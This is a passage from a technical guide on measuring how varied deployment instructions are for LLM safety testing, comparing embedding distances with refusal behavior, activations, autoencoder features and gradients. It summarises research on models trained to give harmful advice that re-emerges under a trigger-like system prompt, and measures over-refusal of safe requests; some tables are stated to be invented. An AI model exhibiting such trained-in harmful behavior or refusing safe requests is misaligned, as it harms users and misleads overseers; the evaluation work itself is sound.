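A model can refuse more unsafe requests either because it has become better at recognizing them or because it has become more willing to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated the two using signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests refused and *F* is the share of safe requests refused, the two measures are

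$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means the model separates safe and unsafe requests better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

The kind of instruction mainly changed the willingness to refuse. Its partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after accounting for the other factors, was 0.286 for *c* and 0.080 for *d′*. Average *c* was 0.553 under instructions to answer and 0.302 under instructions to refuse. If *d′* stays at about 2.4, close to the experiment's average, this drop in *c* raises refusals from about 74% to 82% of unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% of safe requests.

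Making the instructions more explicit also lowered *c*, from 0.506 for vague instructions to 0.363 for instructions with a rule for uncertain cases. It had no statistically significant effect on *d′*. Differences between models were much larger than either effect, with a partial eta squared above 0.9 for both measures.

The instructions changed other behavior too. The model asked for clarification in 47% of responses under instructions to clarify, compared with 32% under other kinds of instructions. Instructions about which rules take priority raised the share of responses that explicitly upheld higher-priority rules from 1.3% to 9.1%. Most responses under those instructions still did not do this, so an instruction's wording imperfectly predicts what the model will do.

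The experiment shows only that short instructions change behavior. It did not measure embedding distance, so the results don't show whether the instructions with the largest effects were far apart in an encoder's space. They also don't show how much wording mattered, because the researchers combined the three wordings of each condition. The 72 instructions would be useful for testing whether embedding distance tracks differences in behavior, because 72 of the 2,556 possible pairs are different wordings of the same condition.

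The results also suggest including safe requests when measuring behavioral distance. If all the requests are unsafe, an instruction that makes the model refuse everything looks the same as one that makes it better at recognizing harm.

### When rewording changes results

A paraphrase pair, the opposite of a minimal contrast pair, uses two different wordings to ask for the same behavior. Models don't always respond identically to both, so testing extra wordings isn't always a waste of test runs.

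In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested 12 prompts for a model that judges whether responses are harmful, with three wordings of each of four designs. The same judge model applied every prompt to the same responses from six models, including itself. For DeepSeek V3's responses, the share judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording within one design changed it by up to 20.1 percentage points. For GPT-4.1's responses, the largest difference was 2.1 points.

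The effect of wording also depended on the type of request. Across the 12 prompts, the share of copyright requests judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points, while the share of harassment requests judged harmful did not vary. Wording seems to matter most when the right judgment is debatable.

These were instructions to a judge, so the figures may not carry over to deployment instructions. But when a model judges behavioral distance, the tester should use the same judge prompt throughout. Otherwise, the measured distance could come from changes in the judge's instructions rather than from differences in behavior.

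Rewording has similar effects in other tasks. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) scored research papers with a Gemma 3 model, using differently worded prompts that had the same meaning. The correlation between the model's scores and the reference scores ranged from 0.176 to 0.279, depending on the wording.

One possible reason that paraphrases affect a language model differently is that the model represents the wordings differently. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tested small models with 12 question templates that had the same meaning. The gap between a model's internal representations of two such prompts tended to grow from layer to layer. Forcing the gap to zero at one layer made the models less sensitive to wording. Two paraphrases can therefore be close together in an encoder's space and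 still have different effects on the model under test.

Paraphrasing a prompt usually changes behavior less than switching to a different task does. Chen and colleagues found that in 118 of 128 comparisons, responses under a paraphrased prompt were closer to responses under the original prompt than responses under an unrelated prompt were. The result is more impressive because some comparisons used different models for the two sets of responses.

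Some surface variety is therefore useful in a test set. Testing three wordings of each important rule can show whether a result depends on phrasing, and an unusual wording that makes a model break a rule is a real finding. But thirty wordings of one rule leave little room for other rules, even if they raise the diversity score.

### Studies that compare embeddings with behavior

A direct test would measure the embedding distance and the difference in behavior for every pair in a set of deployment instructions, then correlate the two. A limited literature search found two studies that come close but none that does exactly this, though one may exist.

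Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice. Every training example included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This technique, called inoculation prompting, aims to keep a model from behaving badly when the instruction is absent. It mostly worked for the smaller model, which gave harmful responses 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction.

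The researchers then tried 18 system prompts, including an empty one, and compared each prompt's embedding with that of the original instruction. Similarity partly predicted the rate of harmful responses, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for the smaller model and 0.51 for the larger one.

A repeat of the experiment used a harmless behavior, writing in capital letters, with the training instruction "You always capitalize your responses." With 20 prompts, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.19, probably because the set included prompts such as "Do not write in uppercase", which is close to the training instruction in topic but asks for the opposite. The set also included prompts such as "Write like a royal herald", which don't mention capital letters but may still lead a model to use them.

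Neither negative correlation is strong evidence of a reversed relationship, because a correlation from 20 prompts must reach about 0.45 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The contrast between the two behaviors is more informative, because the same encoder was moderately useful for one and apparently useless for the other. A tester therefore can't assume that a good result for one behavior applies to another. The study was also limited to distance from a single reference prompt, models with specially trained behavior, and one-sentence prompts.

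Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared many prompts with each other, but measured only accuracy. The prompts came from programs that repeatedly rewrote a system prompt to improve a model's performance on a task. For each task, the researchers plotted a semivariogram, a tool from geology that shows how quickly values become unrelated as distance grows. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the accuracy under prompt *i*, and *N*(*d*) is the number of pairs about *d* apart, the curve is

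$$\gamma(d) = \frac{1}{2N(d)}\sum_{(i,j)\,:\,d_{ij}\approx d}(a_i-a_j)^2$$

The curve is low where prompts have similar accuracy, and it levels off at the distance where one prompt's accuracy no longer helps predict another's. It leveled off at a short distance for writing financial formulas and for completing tasks in apps, and at about four times that distance for labeling financial terms. Nearby prompts tended to perform alike, but how close they had to be depended on the task.

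Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal behavior, since a model can answer 80% of questions correctly with each of two prompts but miss different ones. The prompts for each task were also variations on a single assignment, whereas a set of deployment instructions covers a range of products. An older study, *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024), found the same broad pattern on one reasoning task, but also found cases where a slight change in the prompt greatly changed performance.

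### Testing an encoder with paraphrases and contrasts

The published evidence is thin and varies by behavior, so testers need to check their own encoder. A simple check uses triples, each made up of an original instruction, a paraphrase with very different wording, and a minimal contrast that changes few words but calls for different behavior. The encoder passes if it places the original closer to the paraphrase than to the contrast. Random placement would pass about 50% of the time, and an encoder that responded only to wording would almost never pass.

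The tester should first confirm that the model treats the triples as intended. The paraphrase should change behavior by little more than the noise between repeated runs, and the contrast should cause a clearly larger change. The direction of the change also matters. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) make this point about prompts in general in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*. Changing "answer" to "refuse" should produce more refusals, and a change toward more clarifying questions would not confirm the pair. If the model ignores a rule, the original and the contrast lead to the same behavior, so the triple can't test the encoder.

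The following results are invented to show how a tester might read them.

| What the contrast changes | Triples | Paraphrase closer | Median distance to paraphrase | Median distance to contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or answer | 10 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Exception | 10 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Priority | 10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Restricted subject | 10 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The last row covers rules such as "do not give medical advice" and "do not give legal advice". This encoder detects changes in the restricted subject, but it passes only six of the other 30 triples, or 20%. The 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 37%, so the encoder does worse than random placement on these triples. Ten triples per row are too few to conclude that it handles exceptions better than priorities.

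Because single rules are the easiest case, the tester should also insert all three versions of each rule into the same full-length prompt and repeat the comparison with the chunking and pooling planned for the real test. If changing the company's name moves the embedding farther than reversing the rule does, the distance will mostly reflect names.

### Correlating the two sets of distances

Triples show how an encoder handles carefully chosen differences. To test it on a realistic set of prompts, the tester can measure the embedding distance and the difference in behavior for every pair, then correlate the two. Researchers call this representational similarity analysis. *Robusto-2* (2026) uses it to compare people's and models' answers about driving, and *From Associations to Activations* (2026) to compare language models' word associations with their internal states.

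For *m* prompts, each distance matrix has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distinct entries, since the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. Thirty prompts give 435 pairs. The tester lists the embedding distances and the behavioral distances in the same pair order and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

The 435 pairs are not independent, because each prompt appears in 29 of them, so one unusual prompt can change 29 values. An ordinary significance test would treat the pairs as 435 separate observations and count any correlation above about 0.09 as significant.

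A permutation test avoids this mistake. The tester keeps the embedding matrix as it is and randomly reassigns the prompts in the behavioral matrix, moving each prompt's row and column together. This keeps all of a prompt's distances together but breaks any link with the embeddings. The tester recomputes the correlation and repeats the process, perhaps 999 times. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) used 999 shuffles in a related test of whether models' responses differ by assigned role. If *b* of the 999 shuffled correlations are at least as high as the real one, the *p*-value is

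$$p = \frac{b+1}{999+1}$$

Suppose a tester has ten prompts each for banks, schools and coding tools, including several minimal contrast pairs. The correlation between embedding distance and difference in behavior is 0.31, and four of 999 correlations from shuffled data are at least as high. This gives a *p*-value of 0.005, so a correlation this high would be unlikely by chance alone. However, grouping the prompt pairs by embedding distance shows a more complicated relationship.

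| Embedding distance (invented data) | Pairs | Mean behavioral distance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 24 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 111 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 150 | 0.27 |
| Above 0.5 | 150 | 0.36 |

All 135 pairs in the first two rows are for the same product type, and all 300 in the last two are for different types. The positive correlation comes from differences between product types. Among pairs for the same type, the correlation is −0.2, because the closest pairs include the minimal contrasts. To test this second correlation, the tester should shuffle prompts only within each product type.

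Duplicate removal and nearest-neighbor measures depend on the closest pairs, which make up only 24 of the 435 here and have little influence on the overall correlation. A single correlation can therefore hide errors among the pairs that matter most for these uses.

Noise in the behavioral distances also lowers the correlation. The tester has run every instruction twice, so they can compare the two resulting behavioral matrices. If the matrices correlate at 0.64 with each other, even perfect embedding distances could correlate with either one at only about √0.64, or 0.8. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.31 by 0.8 gives roughly 0.39 as the correlation without noise. If the two behavioral matrices barely correlate, a low correlation with the embeddings is weak evidence about the encoder, and the tester needs more samples.

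In the invented example, the tester could reasonably use the encoder to spread prompts across products and to flag close pairs to read. Automatically deleting one prompt from every close pair would be a mistake because it would remove some of the largest differences in behavior. The tester would also need to write variations in permissions, exceptions and priorities by hand, and repeat the check when testing a different behavior or model.

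## Measuring distance from responses, activations and gradients

Diversity and coverage metrics need only a vector for each prompt or the similarities between prompts. If an encoder's embeddings don't capture important rules, a tester can therefore replace the embeddings and keep the metric. Four possible replacements are based on how a language model responds to an instruction or processes it. The last column of the table assumes 400 instructions and 40 user requests.

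| Replacement | What the vector records | Access needed | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response profile | The model's responses to the same requests | Permission to send requests | 16,000 responses per round of sampling |
| Activations | Numbers the model computes before it responds | The model's weights | 16,000 runs that stop before the response |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Patterns that a second network finds in the activations | The model's weights and a trained autoencoder | 400 runs on the instructions alone |
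| Loss gradients | How training on a response would change a model | The weights of a small model | 16,000 responses and a gradient for each |

### Response profiles

To build response profiles, the tester sends the same list of requests under every instruction, turns each response into numbers, and joins the numbers in a fixed order to form a vector. The numbers can be the response rates used for behavioral distance. With 40 requests and three kinds of response, each instruction has a vector of 120 rates.

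The tester can also embed the responses themselves. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, did this with 550 short contexts about the statistician Ronald Fisher. Half described his work in statistics and half his support for eugenics. The researchers put each context before the same 100 questions, much as a deployment instruction comes before a user's request, and took one response per question from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. If *X<sub>i</sub>* is the table of average response embeddings under context *i*, with one row for each of *m* questions, the distance between two contexts is

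$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\,\|X_i - X_j\|_F$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Multidimensional scaling then turns the table of distances into a short vector for each context.

The first number in these vectors separated the statistics contexts from the eugenics ones. The vectors also helped predict how often the model would answer yes to "Was RA Fisher great?", which was not among the 100 questions. Predictions improved as the researchers added questions to the profile.

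Dividing by *m* can shrink the distance as questions are added, even when the behavior is no more alike. If the responses to every question differ by the same amount, going from 25 questions to 100 halves the distance. Dividing by the square root of *m* avoids this.

Averaging the response embeddings can also hide differences. If a model answers fully half the time and refuses half the time under one instruction, but always answers partially under another, the two averages could be nearly equal. Conversely, an encoder may separate two refusals because one is worded like a pirate's and the other like a plain assistant's. Sorting responses into full answers, partial answers and refusals avoids both problems if the sorting is accurate.

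Of the four replacements, only response profiles work without any model's weights, so they suit commercial models. Their main drawback is the cost of sampling. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) states that this cost rises so steeply with the number of responses that guarantees for very large samples are unrealistic.

### Activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A tester with the model's weights can combine an instruction with a user request, run the model up to the point where its response would begin, and save the last token's hidden state at one layer. If *h*(*q*, *s*) is the hidden state for request *q* under instruction *s*, the distance between instructions *s* and *t* over *Q* requests is

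$$d(s,t) = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\left[1 - \cos\big(h(q,s),\,h(q,t)\big)\right]$$

Comparing the same request under both instructions prevents differences between requests from affecting the distance. Saving hidden states is also much faster than generating responses, taking about 1 hour instead of about 12 in one experiment with 14 models, 20 instructions and 100 questions.

Kwon and colleagues used system prompts to bring back behaviors that models had learned in training, either giving harmful advice or writing in capital letters. They measured how close each prompt's hidden states were to the average hidden state in training, and this closeness predicted the behavior better than text embeddings did. The table compares the rank correlations for the two methods.

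| Behavior | Model size (billions of parameters) | Hidden states | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | 7 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful advice | 14 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Deployment instructions usually have no training examples to use as a reference. But Kwon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared each prompt directly with the original training instruction on the same questions, which is the kind of comparison a tester would make.

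The comparison somewhat favors hidden states, because the researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the highest correlation but did no similar tuning for the text encoder. The best layer in the smaller model was 16 of 28 for harmful advice and 27 of 28 for capital letters, so a layer that works for one behavior may not suit another. The models' special training could also make the link between hidden states and behavior stronger than usual.

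Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, give reasons for caution. They tested 20 system prompts on 17 models with 100 general questions, and measured how much each prompt changed each layer compared with no prompt. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two tables of activations, *X* and *Y*, that have one row per token:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

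They first subtracted each column's average from its entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens have the same relationships to each other in both tables. The researchers counted a layer as changed if its CKA fell below 0.95. The averages below come from the 14 smaller models.

| Kind of system prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A grumpy old man who hates technology | 50.3% |
| Format | Respond only in bullet points | 44.5% |
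| Subject area | A physics professor | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests related to violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | You are a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

The Shakespearean actor persona changed 61.2% of layers, more than any other. Measuring distance inside the model can therefore still reward surface variety, and a tester who chose prompts by how many layers they changed could end up with many colorful characters but few differences in safety rules.

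The safety group also included a permissive prompt, which told the model it had no restrictions. Its pattern of change across layers was almost identical to that of the restrictive prompts, with a correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang conclude that the two kinds of instruction use the same pathways in the model.

The model may represent the two kinds of instruction differently despite these measurements. The correlation compares how much each layer changes and ignores the direction, so two prompts could push the activations in opposite directions and still have matching patterns. CKA can also miss a change entirely. It subtracts the column averages, so if an instruction added the same vector to every token's activations, CKA would stay at exactly 1. Cosine distance between hidden states would usually detect this change.

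The choice of questions may also matter, because a rule about violence or hacking rarely applies to questions about general knowledge or creative writing. Gupta and Tanwisuth used both safe and unsafe requests and found that short instructions to refuse changed how readily models refused. The 0.997 correlation also depends on a single permissive prompt, and Usama and Chang would need to test several more to show that it holds for permissive instructions in general.

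They also report a correlation of 0.761 between changes in the layers and changes in behavior across 17 models, with each model's results averaged over all the system prompts. The prompts changed 68.8% of layers in OLMo-2-7B, whose responses differed a lot from prompt to prompt, and 4.2% in SmolLM2-1.7B, whose responses differed less. This correlation can't show whether prompts with more distant activations lead to more different behavior within a single model, which a tester choosing prompts for that model needs to know. They also measured behavior by overlap in wording, so a new persona could count as a large change even if the model refused exactly the same requests.

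### Sparse-autoencoder features

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one can contribute to many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognizable subject or kind of phrase.

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such features to measure how well a training set covers a task. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on one layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, allowing about 20 features to be active for each token. A feature counts as present in a text if its activation on any token exceeds a threshold. A language model then classifies each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task, based on the passages that activate it most. For detecting toxic messages, a feature that responds to questions about robbery is relevant,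 while one that responds to the word "According" is not.

Feature activation coverage is the number of relevant features present in the new data divided by the number present in a reference set. For test prompts, it is safer to count only features that also occur in the reference set, because other features could push the score above 100%.

Li and colleagues trained models on different datasets and compared the datasets' coverage with the models' performance. The rank correlation was 0.90 for detecting toxic messages and ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 on the other tasks. For toxic messages, measures of spread between embeddings correlated weakly and inconsistently with performance.

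Another experiment separated the effect of the features from the effect of choosing relevant ones. The scores measure how well a model detected toxic messages after different data was added to its training set.

| How the researchers chose the additional data | Score |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 38.97 |
| To fill gaps between clusters of ordinary activations | 45.57 |
| To match randomly chosen autoencoder features | 50.61 |
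| To match missing features relevant to the task | 62.60 |

More than half of the improvement over clusters came from choosing relevant features. An encoder might also do better if a tester first removed text irrelevant to the behavior under test, so the comparison does not show that autoencoder features are always better.

Using the highest activation works better for long deployment instructions than averaging chunks, because one privacy rule can activate its feature no matter how much tool documentation surrounds it, while averaging would dilute the rule. But long prompts tend to raise coverage because they have more opportunities to activate features. A feature for refusals might also respond to both "refuse by default" and "never refuse", so the tester should check whether minimal contrast pairs like these activate different features before relying on the score.

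Coverage also depends on the activation threshold. Raising it from 0 to 2 lowered the coverage of one of Li and colleagues' datasets from 81.8% to 40.7%. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) found that the share of features a set of prompts activates also varies with the model, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. Training an autoencoder took Li and colleagues 4.41 hours on four H100 processors, but testers can reuse it or download an existing one for some open models.

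*Qwen-Scope* (2026) applied autoencoder features to tests instead of training data. It measured how quickly the number of active features stops growing as questions from a benchmark are added, and how few questions are needed to rank 26 versions of a model in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks, these two measures of redundancy had a rank correlation of about 0.85. Benchmark size may explain part of this correlation, because both measures tend to rise with the number of questions.

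The features also showed overlap between benchmarks. Of the features active on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, 63% were also active on MATH, a set of competition problems. Only 10% of the features active on MATH were also active on GSM8K. A tester could compare two collections of deployment instructions in the same way. However, these benchmarks test ability, and questions that help rank models on that may not help find unsafe behavior.

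Variety in a model's internal activations can have little to do with its failures, as the tests of coverage inside image classifiers suggested. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried similar measures, known as neuron coverage, on language models. Coverage reflected the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 settings. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so most of the increase came from the novelty of the inputs.

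### Loss gradients

During training, the loss measures how poorly a model predicts the desired response, and the gradient shows how changing each weight would affect the loss. Two examples with similar gradients would change the model in similar ways, so training on one should also help with the other.

G-Vendi, introduced by Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, is the Vendi score computed from gradients instead of embeddings. For a problem *x* with solution *y*, the vector is

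$$g(x,y) = \frac{-\nabla \log P(y \mid x)}{\|\nabla \log P(y \mid x)\|}$$

The probability comes from a small proxy model with about 500 million weights, so each gradient has about 500 million entries. A random projection reduces each gradient to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. The Vendi score is then computed as usual.

The G-Vendi study compared diversity measures in over 300 training runs on subsets of data written by language models. For sets of 100,000 math problems, G-Vendi had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance on unseen math benchmarks, compared with 0.75 for the Vendi score from embeddings. In a second task, deciding whether one statement follows from another, the correlations were closer, at 0.89 and 0.84. Because random subsets had very similar scores, the study deliberately included some that were unusually varied or repetitive,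 so the correlations would probably be lower among random subsets alone.

Jung and colleagues ran a controlled comparison to test whether the measures give higher scores to superficial variety. They generated one dataset from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, and another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The first had more kinds of reasoning, and the second had more topics and phrasings. The table shows the averages for subsets of 10,000 items.

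| Dataset | Vendi score from embeddings | G-Vendi | Performance on unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More kinds of reasoning | 22.03 | 63.22 | 54.77 |
| More personas | 24.49 | 51.94 | 38.15 |

The embedding score favored the dataset that led to much worse performance. With 50,000 items, the embedding scores were almost equal, at 30.79 and 31.16, but performance still differed by about 21 points. The result shows that variety in topic and phrasing can hide a shortage of the variety that matters for the task. It doesn't show that adding personas is harmful, because the datasets also differed in their example problems.

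The nearest neighbors of individual problems show the same difference. One problem is about three children's Pokemon cards, where the number each child has depends on another's. Its nearest neighbor by embedding is also about Pokemon cards, while its nearest neighbor by gradient is about lemons but has a solution that uses a similar chain of comparisons.

These results concern training data, so applying them to test sets is an inference. A useful training example teaches a model something the other examples don't, while a useful test prompt reveals a failure the other prompts don't. The same prompt may do both when the failure results from a missing skill, but not necessarily when the model ignores a rule it can follow.

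Gradients are also harder to apply here because deployment instructions don't come with responses, as math problems come with solutions. A tester could collect the model's own response to each request and compute the gradient for that response. This takes more computation than a response profile, which needs the same responses but no gradients. A tester could also use one fixed response, such as a standard refusal, under every instruction. The gradient would then show how the proxy model would need to change to make that refusal more likely. Neither approach has evidence comparable to that from the math experiments.

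Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, found ways to reduce the computation. One way is to use gradients from only the last few layers. With Qwen3-0.6B-Base, similarities computed from the last two layers correlated at 0.93 with those from the full gradients. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the correlation was only 0.26 for two layers but 0.92 for three, so a tester needs to check the shortcut against full gradients on a small sample.

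Lee and colleagues also show that a much higher G-Vendi score can bring only a small benefit. Selecting web documents for gradient diversity raised the average score of the training batches from 315 to 520, but the trained model's average benchmark score rose from 52.5 to 52.9.

### Weaknesses of model-based distances

An instruction's text embedding stays the same when a company updates its model, but the response profile and activations can change. Usama and Chang found that the same system prompts changed 33.3% of layers in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1 model and 46.2% in a Gemma 2 model of the same size. After an update, the tester needs to recompute the vectors or at least check a sample. Autoencoder features may transfer better between models. Li and colleagues used features from LLaMA to create training data that also improved Mistral and Qwen models, although this doesn't show that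 test coverage would transfer.

Methods that use fixed requests also miss behavior that those requests don't bring out. If none of the 40 requests concerns refunds, instructions with refund limits of $50 and $5,000 may have identical response profiles, although the difference is obvious from their text.

Helm and colleagues measured how much the choice of requests matters. They trained 50 versions of a model. The training data for half of them included questions about politics and government, which stood in for sensitive information. The rank correlation between the profiles and the amount of sensitive training data was 0.42 with ten requests on that subject and 0.08 with ten on unrelated subjects. It took about 50 unrelated requests to identify the affected models as well as ten relevant ones did.

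A tester should therefore write at least one request for each rule that matters, including requests just inside and just outside any limit. Repeating the measurement with similar requests isn't enough to reveal a gap. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), which profiles models using multiple-choice scenarios, makes the same distinction. Agreement between two halves of a question set shows that a profile is reproducible, but not that it would stay the same if the style of the questions changed.

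Results can be circular when the tester chooses instructions by the same behavior the test is meant to measure. Suppose 400 instructions all have a true failure rate of 10% on one request, and the tester samples five responses under each. By chance, about 33 instructions will produce at least two failures. If the tester selects those 33 and calculates their failure rate from the same responses, it will be at least 40%. New responses under those instructions would fail about 10% of the time.

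Collecting new responses to the same requests only partly solves the problem, because a set of instructions chosen for varied responses to 40 requests will probably look varied on those requests even if it is no more varied than a random set on others. To avoid this, Kwon and colleagues computed similarity on one group of questions and measured behavior on a separate group. A tester can likewise select instructions using one group of requests and evaluate them on another.

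### Screening by text, then by behavior

A two-stage design uses cheap text embeddings to reduce a large pool and more expensive response profiles to make the final selection.

Suppose the tester has 2,000 candidate instructions. Generating five responses to each of 40 requests with each instruction would require 400,000 responses. Reducing the candidates to 300 first lowers this to 60,000.

Before screening, the tester sets aside 50 instructions at random from the full pool. The tester then removes exact copies from the rest, uses embeddings to choose instructions for many kinds of product, and reads close pairs before removing either instruction. The 300 should also include handwritten minimal contrast pairs.

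In the second stage, the tester computes response profiles for the 300 instructions and selects perhaps 50 whose profiles are far apart. Farthest-point selection can do this, but it tends to pick instructions with noisy profiles. To guard against this, the tester can select instructions using three of the five responses to each request, then use the other two to check that the selected instructions still differ.

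A tester who has the model's weights can use hidden states as an extra screen between the two stages. This is worthwhile only if distances between hidden states reflect differences in behavior for that model and those kinds of rule. The tester can check this on a few dozen instructions.

To find what the first stage missed, the tester also computes response profiles for the 50 random instructions, which takes another 10,000 responses, and compares each with the nearest profile among the 300. If 12 of the 50 lead to behavior unlike anything in the screened pool, the same is probably true of about a quarter of the original pool, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 37%. Reading those 12 may reveal a kind of rule or product that the first stage should have kept.

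Finally, the tester runs the 50 selected and 50 random instructions on a new set of requests. The random instructions give a fair estimate of the failure rate across the original pool, and comparing the kinds of failure in the two groups shows whether the selection was worth the effort.
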